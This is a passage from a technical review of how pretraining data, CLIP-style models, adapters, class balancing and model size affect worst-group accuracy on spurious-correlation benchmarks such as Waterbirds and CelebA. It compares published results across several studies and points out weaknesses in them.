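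By this measure, SWAG pretraining produces almost no effective robustness. It improves WGA by about as much as it improves average accuracy.

The measure has two weaknesses, though. The line covers average accuracies from 79% to 85%, so its predictions for the best networks are extrapolated. The average is also unweighted over the test images, so a network that relied less on backgrounds would have a higher average and a higher WGA, and could stay on the line.

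### Pretraining with and without labels

ImageNet pretraining is usually supervised, meaning the network learns to predict each image's label. Self-supervised pretraining uses only the images. SimCLR and MoCo train a network to produce similar features for two altered versions of an image, such as different crops, and different features for different images. Barlow Twins also matches the features of two versions of an image, but it prevents the features from duplicating each other instead of contrasting different images. DINO trains a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself on another crop of the same image. MAE hides most of an image and trains the network to fill in the missing patches.

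All the networks in the next table were pretrained on the same ImageNet-1k images, and only the training signal differs. The table shows WGA on Waterbirds. The figures from Yang and colleagues are for plain ERM with group labels for model selection, and the figures from Liu, Xu and colleagues are for group-balanced batches.

| Pretraining method | ResNet-50, Yang and colleagues | ViT-B, Yang and colleagues | ResNet-50, Liu, Xu and colleagues | ViT-B/16, Liu, Xu and colleagues |
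|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.5 | 51.2 | 80.7 | 76.3 |
| DINO | 72.9 | 63.9 | – | – |
| SimCLR | 70.1 | – | – | – |
| Barlow Twins | 67.3 | – | – | – |
| MoCo | – | – | 82.5 | 84.7 |
| MAE | – | – | – | 81.7 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that supervised pretraining usually performs best. Izmailov and colleagues compared supervised, DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins weights on a fixed ResNet-50 across four datasets and also found supervised pretraining best, though the others were highly competitive.

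The evidence for that ranking is weak on Waterbirds. In Yang and colleagues' results, the supervised ResNet-50 ranks first among the four at 76.5%, but under their other selection rule it scores 67.0% and ranks last, while the three self-supervised scores don't change. The differences are about as large as the variation between runs of a single model.

For vision transformers, the ranking reverses. DINO beats supervised pretraining by 13 points in Yang and colleagues' study, and MoCo beats it by 8 in Liu, Xu and colleagues' study. Supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21k overtakes both, reaching 69.9% in the first study and 88.5% in the second. Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that features learned from a small set of labels are fragile under spurious correlations, and that more data with finer labels fixes this. Their results fit that explanation, but they didn't test it separately.

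Most of these self-supervised methods date from 2020 and 2021, and newer ones are much stronger. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its frozen features are comparable to supervised ones on image classification. On ObjectNet, a test set of household objects in unusual positions and places, it scored 13 points higher than DINOv2. That score is an average over images, so it doesn't show whether worst-group accuracy also improved.

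Self-supervision can also teach a network to ignore the background. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) trains a ResNet-50 to give similar features to generated copies of a Waterbirds image that have different backgrounds. With this stage, GroupDRO reached a WGA of 92.5%, a modest gain over the 89.6% it reached on the same generated images without it.

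### Number of images, number of classes or kind of label?

ImageNet-21k has 11 times as many images as ImageNet-1k and about 22 times as many classes. SWAG has 250 times as many images as ImageNet-21k, but it uses hashtags instead of checked labels. The ViT-B's gains in Yang and colleagues' comparison could come from any of these differences.

In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues varied these properties one at a time. They pretrained several convolutional architectures on altered versions of ImageNet and iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. They then fine-tuned the models on iWildCam, where the task is to identify animals in pictures from automatic cameras, and measured effective robustness on pictures from cameras not in the training data.

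The number of images had the largest effect. Pretraining on 25,000 images gave a clear gain over random weights, while 5,000 gave almost none. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 broader ones reduced robustness only slightly, and pretraining with just five classes was still much better than no pretraining. With the total fixed at 60,000 images, it made no difference whether the dataset had more classes or more images per class. Reducing the variety within each class by up to a factor of three had no effect either.

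Pretraining on computer-generated fractals gave some robustness, but much less than pretraining on natural-looking images, even with ten times as many fractals.

Curation may matter at larger scales too. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reviews the evidence on DINOv2, whose developers assembled a curated set of 142 million images. Pretraining on this set worked better than pretraining on ImageNet-22k, and its advantage over uncurated images was even larger. These results concern general performance on later tasks, not worst-group accuracy.

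iWildCam is difficult because the camera locations are unfamiliar, and none of its groups reverses a pairing the model learned in training. The finding that the number of images matters most may therefore not apply to waterbirds in forests.

Ramanujan and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet's animal classes gave no more robustness on iWildCam than pretraining on its object classes, even though the iWildCam task involves only animals. It is particularly doubtful that this result extends to Waterbirds, because ImageNet-21k includes many of the exact bird species in Waterbirds as classes. Izmailov and colleagues consider this overlap a likely reason for the strong results of networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

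## Does CLIP-style pretraining protect minority groups?

CLIP-style models learn from captions, so researchers can use them to build a classifier from text alone, which they cannot do with models pretrained on labels or hashtags. Such a classifier is not trained on the skewed training set, so it may label a gull in a forest correctly.

Results are mixed and depend mostly on how researchers use the model. On Waterbirds, published worst-group accuracies for the same CLIP ResNet-50 range from 7.9% to 84.3%.

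### No training, a probe and an adapter

In *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, Zhang and Ré (2022) tested CLIP and similar models on nine benchmarks. They froze each pretrained network and compared three ways of classifying with its features.

The first is zero-shot classification, with prompts such as "This is a picture of a waterbird". If $\hat u$ is the image vector and the $\hat v$ are the text vectors of the prompts, all scaled to length one, the model predicts "waterbird" when

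$$\hat u\cdot(\hat v_{\text{waterbird}}-\hat v_{\text{landbird}})>0$$

A linear probe replaces the text vectors with weights fitted to the training images. An adapter keeps the text vectors but first passes the image vector through a small two-layer network, the only part that is trained. Zhang and Ré trained the probes and adapters with ERM on the ordinary, skewed data and chose the settings using group labels on the validation images.

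The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in percent.

| Frozen backbone | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Zero-shot | 36.6 / 92.2 | 74.0 / 81.9 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Linear probe | 7.9 / 93.5 | 11.9 / 94.7 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Adapter | 60.8 / 96.0 | 36.1 / 94.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Zero-shot | 25.7 / 87.3 | 62.1 / 71.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Linear probe | 65.9 / 97.6 | 28.3 / 94.7 |
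| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Adapter | 78.4 / 97.8 | 36.7 / 94.2 |

The Waterbirds averages must be weighted by each group's share of the training set, because a plain average over the test images can't exceed 90% if the worst group scores 7.9%.

On CelebA, training a probe on the ResNet-50 raises average accuracy by 13 points over zero-shot classification but lowers worst-group accuracy by 62 points. Because the training data is skewed, the probe can reduce its loss by relying on signs of sex and by favoring "not blond" overall. Both changes hurt blond men, who are too rare to affect the loss much. The zero-shot classifier isn't fitted to this data, so it can do better than a trained one on the worst group.

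The zero-shot classifier has the opposite fault, and most of its errors on CelebA are non-blond people whom it labels blond. It scores at least 74% on every CelebA group, so blond people can account for at most four of its 18 points of average error. Zhang and Ré also tried WiSE-FT, which blends the outputs of the probe and the zero-shot classifier. It reached a WGA of 85.6% on CelebA, well above either classifier alone, probably because the two kinds of error partly cancel.

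On Waterbirds, the ResNet-50 probe behaves much like a rule that uses only the background. This failure seems to be specific to that backbone. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports results for more CLIP models, where a probe raises WGA over zero-shot classification from 33.6% to 62.9% (ResNet-101), from 47.0% to 56.8% (ViT-B/32) and from 34.0% to 66.5% (ViT-B/16), and by 40 points with ViT-L/14. So a probe usually beats zero-shot classification on Waterbirds, where zero-shot scores are very low, but scores far lower than it on CelebA.

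Zero-shot WGA on Waterbirds doesn't rise with backbone size either. The largest of these five CLIP models, ViT-L/14, has the lowest score, 25.7%.

### How much the prompt matters

In zero-shot classification, the prompts define the classifier, so rewording them changes the accuracy of every group. Zhang and Ré tried several templates for each dataset and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation images. This selection uses group labels, although zero-shot classification involves no training. Zhu and colleagues used "a photo of a waterbird" and similar wording.

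Both teams also tested group prompts, which name the spurious attribute as well as the class, as in "a waterbird on a land background". The table shows the WGA each team measured with the same OpenAI models.

| Prompts | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class only, Zhang and Ré | 36.6 | 25.7 | 74.0 | 62.1 |
| Class only, Zhu and colleagues | 54.2 | 26.5 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
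| Class and group, Zhang and Ré | 55.9 | 27.4 | 70.8 | 72.4 |
| Class and group, Zhu and colleagues | 46.4 | 25.4 | 53.4 | 66.9 |

With class prompts, the WGA reported by Zhang and Ré differs from that reported by Zhu and colleagues by 18 points for the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and by 35 points for the ViT-L/14 on CelebA. The CelebA difference looks like a shifted decision threshold. Zhang and Ré report the higher WGA for the ViT-L/14, but an average accuracy of only 71.9%, against 85.9% in Zhu and colleagues' results. Prompt wording that makes the model more likely to answer "blond" would raise accuracy on blond men and lower it on the far more numerous people who aren't blond.

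Group prompts do not reliably improve WGA. They raise the ResNet-50's WGA on Waterbirds by 19 points in one study and lower it by eight in the other. They barely change the ViT-L/14's WGA on Waterbirds but raise it on CelebA in both studies. The class names may be part of the problem on Waterbirds, since "waterbird" and "landbird" each contain the name of a background.

Zero-shot baselines for the same CLIP model can differ even within one paper. Zhang and Ré report a WGA of 36.6% on Waterbirds for the zero-shot ResNet-50 in their main results and 49.8% in their extended results. *Spuriousness-Aware Guided Prompt Exploration* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 48.4% for the same model. A ten-point improvement over "zero-shot CLIP" therefore means little unless both figures come from the same prompts.

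Several recent methods optimize the prompt. Ye and colleagues search for prompts that depend less on spurious cues. *BiPrompt* (2026) adjusts both the image side and the text side, and reports the highest WGA on Waterbirds among the zero-shot methods it compares. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* tests many wordings at once, replacing "land" with forest, mountain, terrain and ground, and "water" with ocean, sea, lake and river, so that a result doesn't depend on one phrase.

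### Does the background mislead a zero-shot model?

Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, used a ViT-L/14 pretrained on LAION-2B instead of OpenAI's data. Without fine-tuning, its WGA was 50.8% on Waterbirds and 79.6% on CelebA, both well above the OpenAI ViT-L/14's scores in the table. The pretraining data may explain the gap, but the prompts may also differ, and the table shows that wording alone can change a score by that much. The LAION model's average accuracy on Waterbirds was only 77.8%, probably a plain average over test images.

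They propose that zero-shot failures come from "spurious inversion", in which image patches showing the background match a prompt like "a photo of a bird" better than patches showing the bird. They reason that birds vary much more in appearance than the scenery behind them, so pretraining on captions associates the words more strongly with the scenery.

However, their direct measurement of this is circular. They divide each image into segments without using labels, and on datasets where they expect a misleading background, they treat the segment that matches the prompt least as the object, so the background necessarily scores higher than the bird. For CelebA they reverse the rule, which also reverses the result.

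Their masking experiment is better evidence. Blacking out everything outside the segment chosen as the bird raised WGA on Waterbirds from 50.8% to 66.5% and average accuracy by three points. The chosen segment must therefore contain the bird fairly often, and the background must be lowering accuracy. On CelebA, where the spurious attribute is in the face itself, masking lowered WGA from 79.6% to 65.2%.

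On Waterbirds, the model still misclassified a third of the worst group after masking. Bad segmentation will explain some of these errors. Others may occur because the model doesn't know which species count as a "landbird", a word few people would put in a caption.

### Contrastive adapters

Zhang and Ré suspected that CLIP's features contain enough information to classify every group, but that the usual training doesn't use it. They noticed that models with low WGA place images of the same class but different groups far apart. Their method, the contrastive adapter, trains the same small network as before but adds a loss that pulls those images together.

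1. Compute the frozen CLIP features of all training images and the text vector of each class.
2. Make a first guess at every training image's class without using its label. Zero-shot predictions serve for most datasets. For Waterbirds and CelebA, Zhang and Ré sorted the images into two clusters instead.
3. Take each image whose guess is wrong as an anchor. These images are likely to come from a minority group.
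4. For each anchor, draw 2,048 positives, which are images of the same class with a correct guess. Draw 2,048 negatives from the 4,096 images of the other class that lie nearest to the anchor.
5. Update the adapter $f$ to bring the anchor $u$ closer to its positives $p$ than to its negatives $m$, by minimizing

$$-\frac1P\sum_{p}\log\frac{e^{f(u)\cdot f(p)/t}}{e^{f(u)\cdot f(p)/t}+\sum_{m}e^{f(u)\cdot f(m)/t}}$$

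6. Alternate this with ordinary classification training against the text vectors, on data where wrongly and correctly guessed images are equally common within each class.

Here $P$ is the number of positives, and the temperature $t$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest images.

Contrastive adapters raised worst-group accuracy over zero-shot classification on all nine benchmarks, by 8.5 to 56.0 points. The smallest gain was on Amazon product reviews, one of the two text datasets, and the largest was on Living-17, which sorts animals into broad classes. On the other CLIP backbones, from ResNet-101 to ViT-B/16, the adapters reached 80.7% to 83.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with zero-shot scores of 33.6% to 47.0%. With only 100 Waterbirds training images, including one from the smallest group, the adapter beat zero-shot classification by 20.8 points.

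In Zhang and Ré's ablation on the ResNet-50, the contrastive loss helped more on Waterbirds and resampling helped more on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the contrastive loss alone raised the ERM adapter's WGA from 60.8% to 75.2%, while resampling alone lowered it to 56.3%. On CelebA, resampling alone raised WGA from 36.1% to 84.5%, and the contrastive loss alone raised it only to 51.4%. Using both gave the best result on each dataset, 83.7% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA.

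The method doesn't always improve on ERM. On Living-17, whose training groups are nearly equal in size, the ordinary adapter did better, with 70.7% against 62.0%. The method also reduces average accuracy, which on Waterbirds fell from 96.0% with the ordinary adapter to 89.4%.

### Finding the minority images by removing the class

Contrastive adapters depend on an initial guess about which images belong to minority groups, and that guess is poor. When Zhu and colleagues tested it on the Waterbirds training set with a CLIP ResNet-50, it caught 46.4% of the worst group's images, and only 15.6% of the images it flagged belonged to that group. Their method, Project-Probe-Aggregate (PPA), gets better guesses by making the first classifier deliberately bad.

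1. **Project.** Delete from each image's features everything that lies along the text vectors of the class names. If the rows of $Z$ are those vectors, the projection is $\Pi=I-Z^\top(ZZ^\top)^{-1}Z$. Train a linear classifier on what remains. With much of the bird information gone, the classifier has to lean on the scenery.
2. **Probe.** Treat the images that this classifier gets wrong as the minority. Combining right or wrong with the two classes gives four presumed groups. Train a second linear classifier, on the full features, to predict the presumed group.
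3. **Aggregate.** Add up the second classifier's weight vectors for the groups that belong to each class. This leaves one ordinary linear classifier for waterbirds and landbirds.

Without a correction for group size, the second step would again disadvantage the rare groups. During training, Zhu and colleagues add $\tau\ln\beta_g$ to the score of each group $g$, where $\beta_g$ is the group's share of the training images and $\tau$ is a setting close to one. This term accounts for how common each group is, so the learned weights don't need to include it. Leaving the term out at test time gives a classifier that treats all groups as equally common.

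PPA's first classifier identified 80.4% of the worst group's images, and 44.3% of the images it flagged as worst-group belonged to that group. The table compares PPA's accuracy with that of contrastive adapters and two methods that use the true group labels, all on frozen CLIP features. Each cell gives WGA, then average accuracy.

| Method | Group labels in training? | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
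|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive adapter | No | 83.7 / 89.4 | 90.0 / 90.7 | 86.9 / 96.2 | 84.6 / 90.4 |
| PPA | No | 84.3 / 88.3 | 91.1 / 92.1 | 87.2 / 94.6 | 90.4 / 91.0 |
| DFR | Yes | 73.2 / 83.8 | 80.0 / 92.8 | 89.7 / 97.8 | 85.6 / 90.8 |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 75.1 / 83.8 | 84.1 / 89.5 | 90.8 / 96.4 | 88.3 / 91.2 |

PPA's lead over contrastive adapters is at most about a point, except on CelebA with the ViT-L/14, where it is almost six points. PPA relies mostly on its correction for group size. Removing that correction lowers the ResNet-50's WGA to 54.4% on Waterbirds and 29.4% on CelebA, while removing the projection lowers it to 81.6% and 70.0%. Using the true groups instead of the presumed ones would add only 2.5 points on Waterbirds and 0.4 on CelebA.

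PPA and the contrastive adapter still need group labels, because both teams chose the final model by its WGA on validation images with those labels. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) removes the need for minority images in training. Its method, BAP, builds features that ignore the background, and it performs almost the same whether 95% or 100% of the training birds appear on the matching background. With a CLIP ConvNeXt, BAP beat all the baselines at 95%, including one that reached a WGA of 88.9%.

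CLIP pretraining only partly explains these scores. Zhang and Ré list published results for ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet and then trained in full with methods that target the worst group. The best of these methods, Spread Spurious Attribute, reaches a worst-group accuracy of 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA. A CLIP backbone with a contrastive adapter roughly matches those results, and its main advantage is that it trains only about 1% as many parameters.

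### Fine-tuning from CLIP weights

Yang and colleagues included CLIP models in their comparison of pretraining datasets. They kept only the image encoder, without the text vectors, and fine-tuned all its weights. The table gives WGA on Waterbirds for ERM and for DFR, which replaces the last layer after fine-tuning. "With" and "without" refer to group labels.

| ViT-B pretrained on | ERM, with | ERM, without | DFR, with | DFR, without |
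|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 40.4 | 26.5 | 78.2 | 77.4 |
| LAION-2B (CLIP) | 39.6 | 45.2 | 75.5 | 78.4 |
| ImageNet-1k | 51.2 | 49.4 | 80.4 | 81.2 |
| ImageNet-21k | 69.9 | 69.9 | 87.2 | 88.9 |
| SWAG | 82.7 | 82.7 | 87.5 | 88.6 |

Under ERM, the CLIP models have the lowest worst-group accuracy of the 11 pretrained networks that Yang and colleagues tested on Waterbirds. They trail the ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k by 25 to 43 points, even though OpenAI's CLIP was pretrained on 29 times as many images and the LAION-2B CLIP on about 165 times as many. The quantity of pretraining data therefore doesn't determine worst-group accuracy by itself.

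Retraining the final layer with DFR adds 33 to 51 points to the CLIP models' worst-group accuracy and closes much of their gap with the ImageNet-21k models. Most of their failure under ERM therefore lies in a final layer that gives too much weight to the background. About ten points of the gap remain after retraining, and those must come from the features.

Fine-tuning itself may have damaged the features. Zhu and colleagues' linear probes on frozen CLIP models reached 56.8% with the ViT-B/32 and 66.5% with the ViT-B/16, 16 to 40 points above the fine-tuned OpenAI model, although both the probes and the fine-tuned model were trained with ERM. Contrastive adapters and PPA reached 81% to 84% on the same frozen backbones without group labels in training, also beating DFR on the fine-tuned ones. These comparisons are across studies with different training recipes, but the frozen backbones did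 better in all of them.

A well-known cause of such damage is that fine-tuning starts with a random final layer, and the early updates change the features to suit it. Kumar and colleagues, whose work Zhang and Ré summarize, found that full fine-tuning beats a linear probe on data like the training set but does worse on shifted data. They recommend fitting a linear probe first and fine-tuning from there. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhang and Ré tried this on Waterbirds, so their results don't show how many points it would recover.

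The content of the captions may also matter. A caption often mentions where a picture was taken, so pretraining teaches the model features that describe the scenery, and the skewed Waterbirds data then makes those features useful for predicting the label. ImageNet-21k's labels instead train a model to tell bird species apart. This would explain why CLIP models do worse than even the ImageNet-1k ViT-B, though Yang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

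Another possible explanation for the CLIP models' poor results is the training recipe. Yang and colleagues trained every image model with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), while people usually fine-tune CLIP's transformers with the AdamW optimizer and very small learning rates. The SWAG ViT-B did well with SGD, so the optimizer isn't bad for transformers in general, but it may suit CLIP weights particularly badly. The CLIP models also didn't do poorly on every dataset. On CheXpert chest X-rays, the LAION-2B model's WGA under ERM was 49.2%, slightly above the 47.5% of the ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

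## Do larger models do better on the worst group?

The networks pretrained on the most images are often also the largest, like the ViT-H/14 that did best in Mehta and colleagues' linear probes. To isolate the effect of size, researchers train several sizes of one architecture from the same kind of starting weights.

Results for larger models range from clearly lower accuracy on the worst group to a gain of about 12 points. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in training objective, starting weights and class balance.

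### Larger models trained with group weights

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied overparameterized models, which are much larger than needed to fit every training image. On CelebA, they trained a ten-layer ResNet and varied its width, the number of filters in each layer. On Waterbirds, they froze a pretrained ResNet-18, passed its features through a layer of random weights, and fitted a linear classifier to that layer's outputs. They used the number of these outputs as the model size.

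They did not use plain ERM for this. They minimized a reweighted objective, which divides each image's loss by its group's share $\hat p_g$ of the training set:

$$\hat R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

On Waterbirds, this method weights a mistake on a waterbird on land 62 times as heavily as a mistake on a landbird on land. It needs a group label for every training image.

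As the models grew past the size at which they fit the whole training set, average test error improved but worst-group error got worse. Part of the reason is that the weights on the training images stop mattering. A small model can't fit every image, so the weights determine which errors it makes. A large model can push the loss on every image close to zero, and multiplying a loss that small by 62 still leaves it close to zero.

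That doesn't explain why the large model relies on the background, though. It could also reach zero training error by learning to recognize birds.

### Memorizing the exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model. Each image has a label $y=\pm1$ and a spurious attribute $a=\pm1$, with $a=y$ in the majority groups and $a=-y$ in the minority groups. A linear classifier receives three kinds of input:

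$$x_{\text{core}}\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma_{\text{core}}^2),\qquad x_{\text{spu}}\sim\mathcal N(a,\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2),\qquad x_{\text{noise}}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N}I_N\right)$$

The core feature stands for the bird and the spurious feature for the background. The $N$ noise inputs contain no information about the label, but they differ from image to image, so a classifier can use them to memorize individual training images. Increasing $N$ represents increasing the model size.

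When $N$ is very large, the noise vectors of different images are almost perpendicular. The classifier can then raise the score of one training image by an amount $c$ without affecting the others, by adding a multiple of that image's noise vector to its weights. This adds about $c^2/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ to the squared length of the weight vector. When a model can fit every training image, gradient descent tends toward the solution with the smallest weights. If memorizing accounts for most of the weight vector's squared length, that is roughly the solution that memorizes the fewest images.

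Suppose 5% of the images are exceptions to the usual background, as in Waterbirds, and the background is almost noiseless. A classifier that used only the background would have to memorize those 5%. If $\sigma_{\text{core}}=1$, the core feature (the bird) points to the wrong class in about 16% of all images, because $\Phi(-1)\approx0.16$, and a classifier that used only the bird would have to memorize those. Relying on the background therefore requires less memorization. But memorization doesn't help on test images, which have new noise, so a classifier that relies on the background mislabels most waterbirds in forests.

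Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the overparameterized classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, while the reweighted classifier without any noise inputs stays below 1/4. The proof assumes a far smaller minority than Waterbirds has, so it shows that the mechanism is possible but doesn't predict error rates on real images. In their simulations and image experiments, the harm from overparameterization depended on how much the majority outnumbers the minority and on how informative the spurious feature is relative to the core feature, measured as $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2/\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2$.

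If this argument is right, it should also help to discard majority images until all groups are the same size. As many images then go against the usual background as match it, so a model gains nothing by relying on the background. Large models trained on such subsets did well on minority groups, while large models trained with group weights on all the data did not. However, this method discards most of the data, leaving 224 of the 4,795 training images on Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 on CelebA.

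### Plain ERM with deeper and wider networks

Most people who fine-tune a classifier have no group labels and use ERM. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested whether larger models also do worse on the worst group in that setting. They fine-tuned ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, VGGs (an older convolutional family without shortcuts) of several depths, and narrower and wider versions of ResNet-18 and MobileNet, a family designed for phones. They also trained ResNets from random weights. They trained every model to convergence and reported the mean error over the last ten epochs.

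On Waterbirds, larger pretrained models had a lower worst-group error in every family. Size made almost no difference on CelebA or on a second CelebA task, in which the class is lipstick and the spurious attribute is earrings. Networks trained from random weights neither improved nor got worse with size on any dataset.

Pham and colleagues write that a pretrained ResNet-152 lowers the worst-group error on Waterbirds by "approximately 18.39%" compared with a ResNet-18, but they don't specify whether this means percentage points or a share of the ResNet-18's error. Elsewhere they report an ERM worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on Waterbirds, an error of about 60%. If the ResNet-18 had a similar error, a relative reduction of 18% would be about 11 points. The gain is substantial either way, but 39.5% is a very poor starting point, about 30 points below the usual ERM baseline for a ResNet-50.

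They used the same training settings for all sizes within a family, so some of the gain could come from settings that happened to suit the larger networks. The research notes *the effects of scale on worst-group performance* (2022) describe a smaller check that also found some benefit of size. A first round, with one run per setting, showed no consistent trends. Averaging 11 runs of each pretrained ResNet showed a weak benefit on Waterbirds and no consistent benefit on CelebA.

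These results are consistent with the experiments that used group weights. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues also tried plain ERM and found high worst-group error at every size. When Pham and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds experiment with ERM on frozen ResNet-18 features, worst-group error fell as they added features, then stayed around 50%, which is no better than chance.

### Adding class balance

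Pham and colleagues did not rebalance the classes. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1 in the Waterbirds training set, and non-blond people outnumber blond people by 5.7 to 1 in CelebA. The imbalance in CelebA probably accounts for part of the low accuracy on blond men, and there is no obvious reason a larger backbone would fix that.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, varied model size and class balance together. They fine-tuned three model families pretrained on ImageNet-1k, including ConvNeXt-V2, a successor to ConvNeXt, and Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image.

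| Family | Sizes | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | Atto, Femto, Pico, Nano, Tiny, Base | 3.4 to 87.7 |
| ResNet | 18, 34, 50, 101, 152 layers | 11.2 to 58.1 |
| Swin | Tiny, Small, Base | 29 to 88 |

They trained every model to completion, without stopping early at a good epoch, and averaged three runs. They compared ordinary ERM with four ways of balancing the classes, none of which needs group labels:

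- Subsetting discards images from the larger class at random until both classes are the same size.
- Upsampling keeps all the images but draws the smaller class more often, so that each training batch has about as many images of one class as of the other.
- Upweighting multiplies the loss on the smaller class by the ratio between the class sizes.
- Mixture balancing, their own proposal, discards some of the larger class and then upsamples the smaller one.

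The best class-balancing method depends on where the minority groups are. In CelebA, the only small group is blond men, who belong to the smaller class. Subsetting keeps all 1,387 of them and raises their share of the training set from 0.9% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds, landbirds on water belong to the larger class, so subsetting cuts them from 184 images to about 56 and lowers WGA. With upsampling and upweighting, WGA on CelebA collapsed, falling steadily during training. LaBonte and colleagues think the network overfits to the few blond men, whose images it processes repeatedly.

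With a ConvNeXt-V2 Base, the best method on Waterbirds was mixture balancing with two landbirds for every waterbird, with a WGA of 81.1%. On CelebA it was subsetting, with 74.1%. Choosing the method by validation accuracy on the worse class led to the same choices as using WGA, so this recipe works without group labels.

With suitable balancing, WGA rose with model size on both datasets for ConvNeXt-V2. *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a thesis by one of LaBonte's co-authors, reports that WGA on Waterbirds with mixture balancing rose from 69.2% for Atto to 81.1% for Base, which has about 26 times as many parameters. WGA kept improving well past the size at which the models fit every training image, where Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues saw larger size begin to hurt WGA. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable balancing method, WGA stayed flat or fell as the models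 grew. The worst declines were on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments rather than images.

LaBonte and colleagues also repeated the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues. On Waterbirds, class balancing greatly increased the benefit of size, whether they fine-tuned the whole network or trained only the last layer. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy a lot at every size, but larger ResNets still did no better than smaller ones. The evidence that size helps on CelebA therefore comes mainly from ConvNeXt-V2, and Swin behaved similarly.

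Even with these gains, the balanced ConvNeXt-V2 Base trails a ResNet-50 with DFR by 12 to 14 points, despite having almost four times as many parameters. DFR does, however, need group labels. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that size affects average accuracy and WGA in very different ways, but they plot size against average accuracy on the training images, so we can't tell from their plot whether WGA rose by more than average test accuracy predicts.

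### Spread-out features in minority groups

Balanced classes still leave a gap between groups, and LaBonte and colleagues looked for its source in the features. For each group $g$, they took the feature vectors $z_i$ that go into the final layer and computed their covariance matrix, which describes how the vectors spread around the group's mean $\bar z_g$:

$$\Sigma_g=\frac{1}{|\Omega_g|}\sum_{i\in\Omega_g}(z_i-\bar z_g)(z_i-\bar z_g)^\top,\qquad \rho^{(y)}=\frac{\lambda_1(\Sigma_{\text{minority in }y})}{\lambda_1(\Sigma_{\text{majority in }y})}$$

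Here $\Omega_g$ is the set of images in the group, and the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ is the variance along the direction in which the features vary most. The ratio $\rho^{(y)}$ compares the minority and majority groups within one class. For example, a value above one for waterbirds means that the features of waterbirds on land are more scattered than those of waterbirds on water. The final layer separates the classes with a single flat boundary, and a more scattered group is more likely to have images on the wrong side of it.

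LaBonte and colleagues call this difference spectral imbalance. The ratio was at least one for both classes on Waterbirds and CelebA in every run, except for one class in a single CelebA run. In most cases, the class with the larger ratio also had the larger accuracy gap between its groups.

The evidence is suggestive at best. A covariance matrix estimated from few vectors tends to overstate its largest eigenvalue, and the smallest Waterbirds group has only 56 training images, so part of the imbalance there may come from the group's size alone. Zhang writes that the imbalance becomes more pronounced in larger models, but the measurements, including the eigenvalues in the thesis, all come from one size of vision model, the ConvNeXt-V2 Nano, so they can't link the imbalance to scale. If Zhang is right, the growing imbalance would help explain why scaling without class balance can hurt, but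 not why scaling with class balance helps.

### How the results fit together

The table summarizes how WGA changed with model size in each setting.

| Study | Training | Starting weights | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues | Group weights | Frozen pretrained features (Waterbirds), random (CelebA) | Falls in large models | Falls in large models |
| Pham and colleagues | ERM | ImageNet-1k | Rises | Flat |
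| Pham and colleagues | ERM | Random | Flat | Flat |
| LaBonte and colleagues, ConvNeXt-V2 | ERM, no class balance | ImageNet-1k | Flat or falls | Flat or falls |
| LaBonte and colleagues, ConvNeXt-V2 | ERM, suitable class balance | ImageNet-1k | Rises | Rises |
| LaBonte and colleagues, ResNet | ERM, class balance | ImageNet-1k | Rises | Flat |

The sharpest conflict comes from differences in the training objective. Group weights make small models much better on the worst group, but that advantage fades once a model can fit all the training data. ERM never provides this advantage, so none is lost as models grow. LaBonte and colleagues describe the experiments of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues as ordinary ERM on imbalanced classes, which makes the findings look more contradictory than they are. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) correctly describes the experiments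 as a result about reweighting. In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022), Maity, Roy and colleagues similarly note that larger ERM models do better on minority groups when the groups are unknown, while subsampling to equal group sizes works best when they are known.

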